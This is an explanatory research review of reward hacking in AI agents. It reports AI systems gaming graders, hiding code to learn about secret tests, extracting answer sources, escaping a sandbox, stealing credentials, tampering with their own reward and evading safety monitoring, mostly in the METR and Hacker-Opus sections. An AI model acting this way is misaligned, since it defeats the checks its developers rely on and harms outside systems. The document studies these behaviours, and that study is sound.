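*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, for example by overwriting the tests that check a program. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found so much reward hacking by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's abilities. METR estimates a model's *50 percent time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

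| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect such rates, so they don't measure only the model's tendencies. In August 2026, METR also reported that a group of OpenAI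 agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Neither METR's evaluation nor that report shows whether reward hacking during training caused the behavior. A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tested this more directly. According to Højmark and colleagues, it found that training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike their training prompts. Changing the training prompts so that the hack was closer to what the developers asked for partly prevented this.

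In a larger experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be hackable. The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in those environments and went much further in simulated ones. It broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks. The comparison makes reward hacking a plausible cause, but the researchers deliberately chose hackable environments, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

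Training a model to hack also increases the grader gap. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to hack. Its gap averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged to have learned the habit of hacking less thoroughly.

### Other differences between predictors and agents

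So far, reinforcement-trained agents have pursued high scores much more visibly than base models have pursued low loss. This fits the second prediction better than the first, but the two kinds of model differ in many ways besides how directly their scores depend on their behavior.

Agents begin as predictors trained on text that includes discussion of training, rewards and graders. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples to copy. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent on tasks that invited it, and reasoning about maximizing reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent. Documents that described Claude as never hacking reduced hacking to 3.5 percent but also increased reasoning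 about reward, to 2.2 percent.

Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. They trained models on about 150 million tokens of documents about hacking, a far higher concentration than in ordinary training text. More realistic training afterward reduced the effects considerably and removed almost all of the most harmful behavior. But in another experiment, models trained on documents about Claude hacking showed more reward-seeking after reinforcement learning that encouraged hacking. Training on documents about reward may therefore make it easier for later training to turn reward into a goal.

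Next-token training alone can't explain the trend in o3. The early and late checkpoints came from the same model and shared the same next-token training, but only the late one strongly followed the grader. Both checkpoints came from training that scored whole tasks, so the comparison shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, but not whether a score that depended more directly on behavior would have had less effect.

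Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because agents in these studies are generally more capable than the base models whose entropy researchers have measured, and a model has to be fairly capable to work out what a grader checks. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, reading about reward hacking increased reasoning about reward more in larger models than in smaller ones. Reinforcement learning also made o3 more capable between the early and late checkpoints, so better reasoning might partly explain its growing attention to the grader.

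An agent can also often inspect how its score is computed. One o3 checkpoint found a file in its working environment that contained the grading program, and added an unrelated piece of code because the file checked for it. A base model has no such file and no way to open one. The agent's score is far from its actions in steps and time, but it is easier to observe than next-token loss. Reproductive success is also far from the behavior that affects it, yet natural selection gave animals appetites rather than a habit of studying reproduction. If distance alone led systems to model their scores, animals should have done so too. Being able to observe the score and having prior knowledge seem at least as important.

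A controlled experiment could train copies of one base model on the same tasks, scoring some copies after every action and others only at the end. Half the copies in each group could inspect the grader. Researchers could then change the copies' beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and compare how much each group's behavior changes. They could also include copies trained only on next-token prediction, although these would need some way to act on the tasks.

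### Whether agents value the score for itself

An agent may exploit a grader without representing the score. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always sets the testing software to skip difficult tests, a habit that training could reinforce even if the model never represented reward. The grader gap is better evidence that a model represents reward, because a fixed habit would not change with the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. At least in the settings that the researchers tested, the late o3 checkpoint chose its actions partly because it expected the grader to reward them, and in that sense it pursued the grader's approval.

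The approval could still be a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to the model's other goals. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish an agent that values approval for itself from one that uses it as a means. They also found that some models recognize tests of reward-seeking and side with the user because they expect the test to reward that, so a small gap in a capable model is ambiguous too.

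Hacker-Opus offers some evidence about why a model behaves this way. Qi and colleagues found that it sought reward within the current task, but they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the task, tried to preserve itself or sabotaged research. The last three would be expected of a model that wanted high scores mainly to protect a long-term goal, although such a model might hide them. Hacker-Opus also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring meant for deployed models to cheat on a task. If it understood that it was no longer in training, a high score could not have protected its parameters from change. That fits a desire for the score itself, or a general habit of doing whatever a grader would reward. When there was no clear grader, it appeared to behave as its developers intended.
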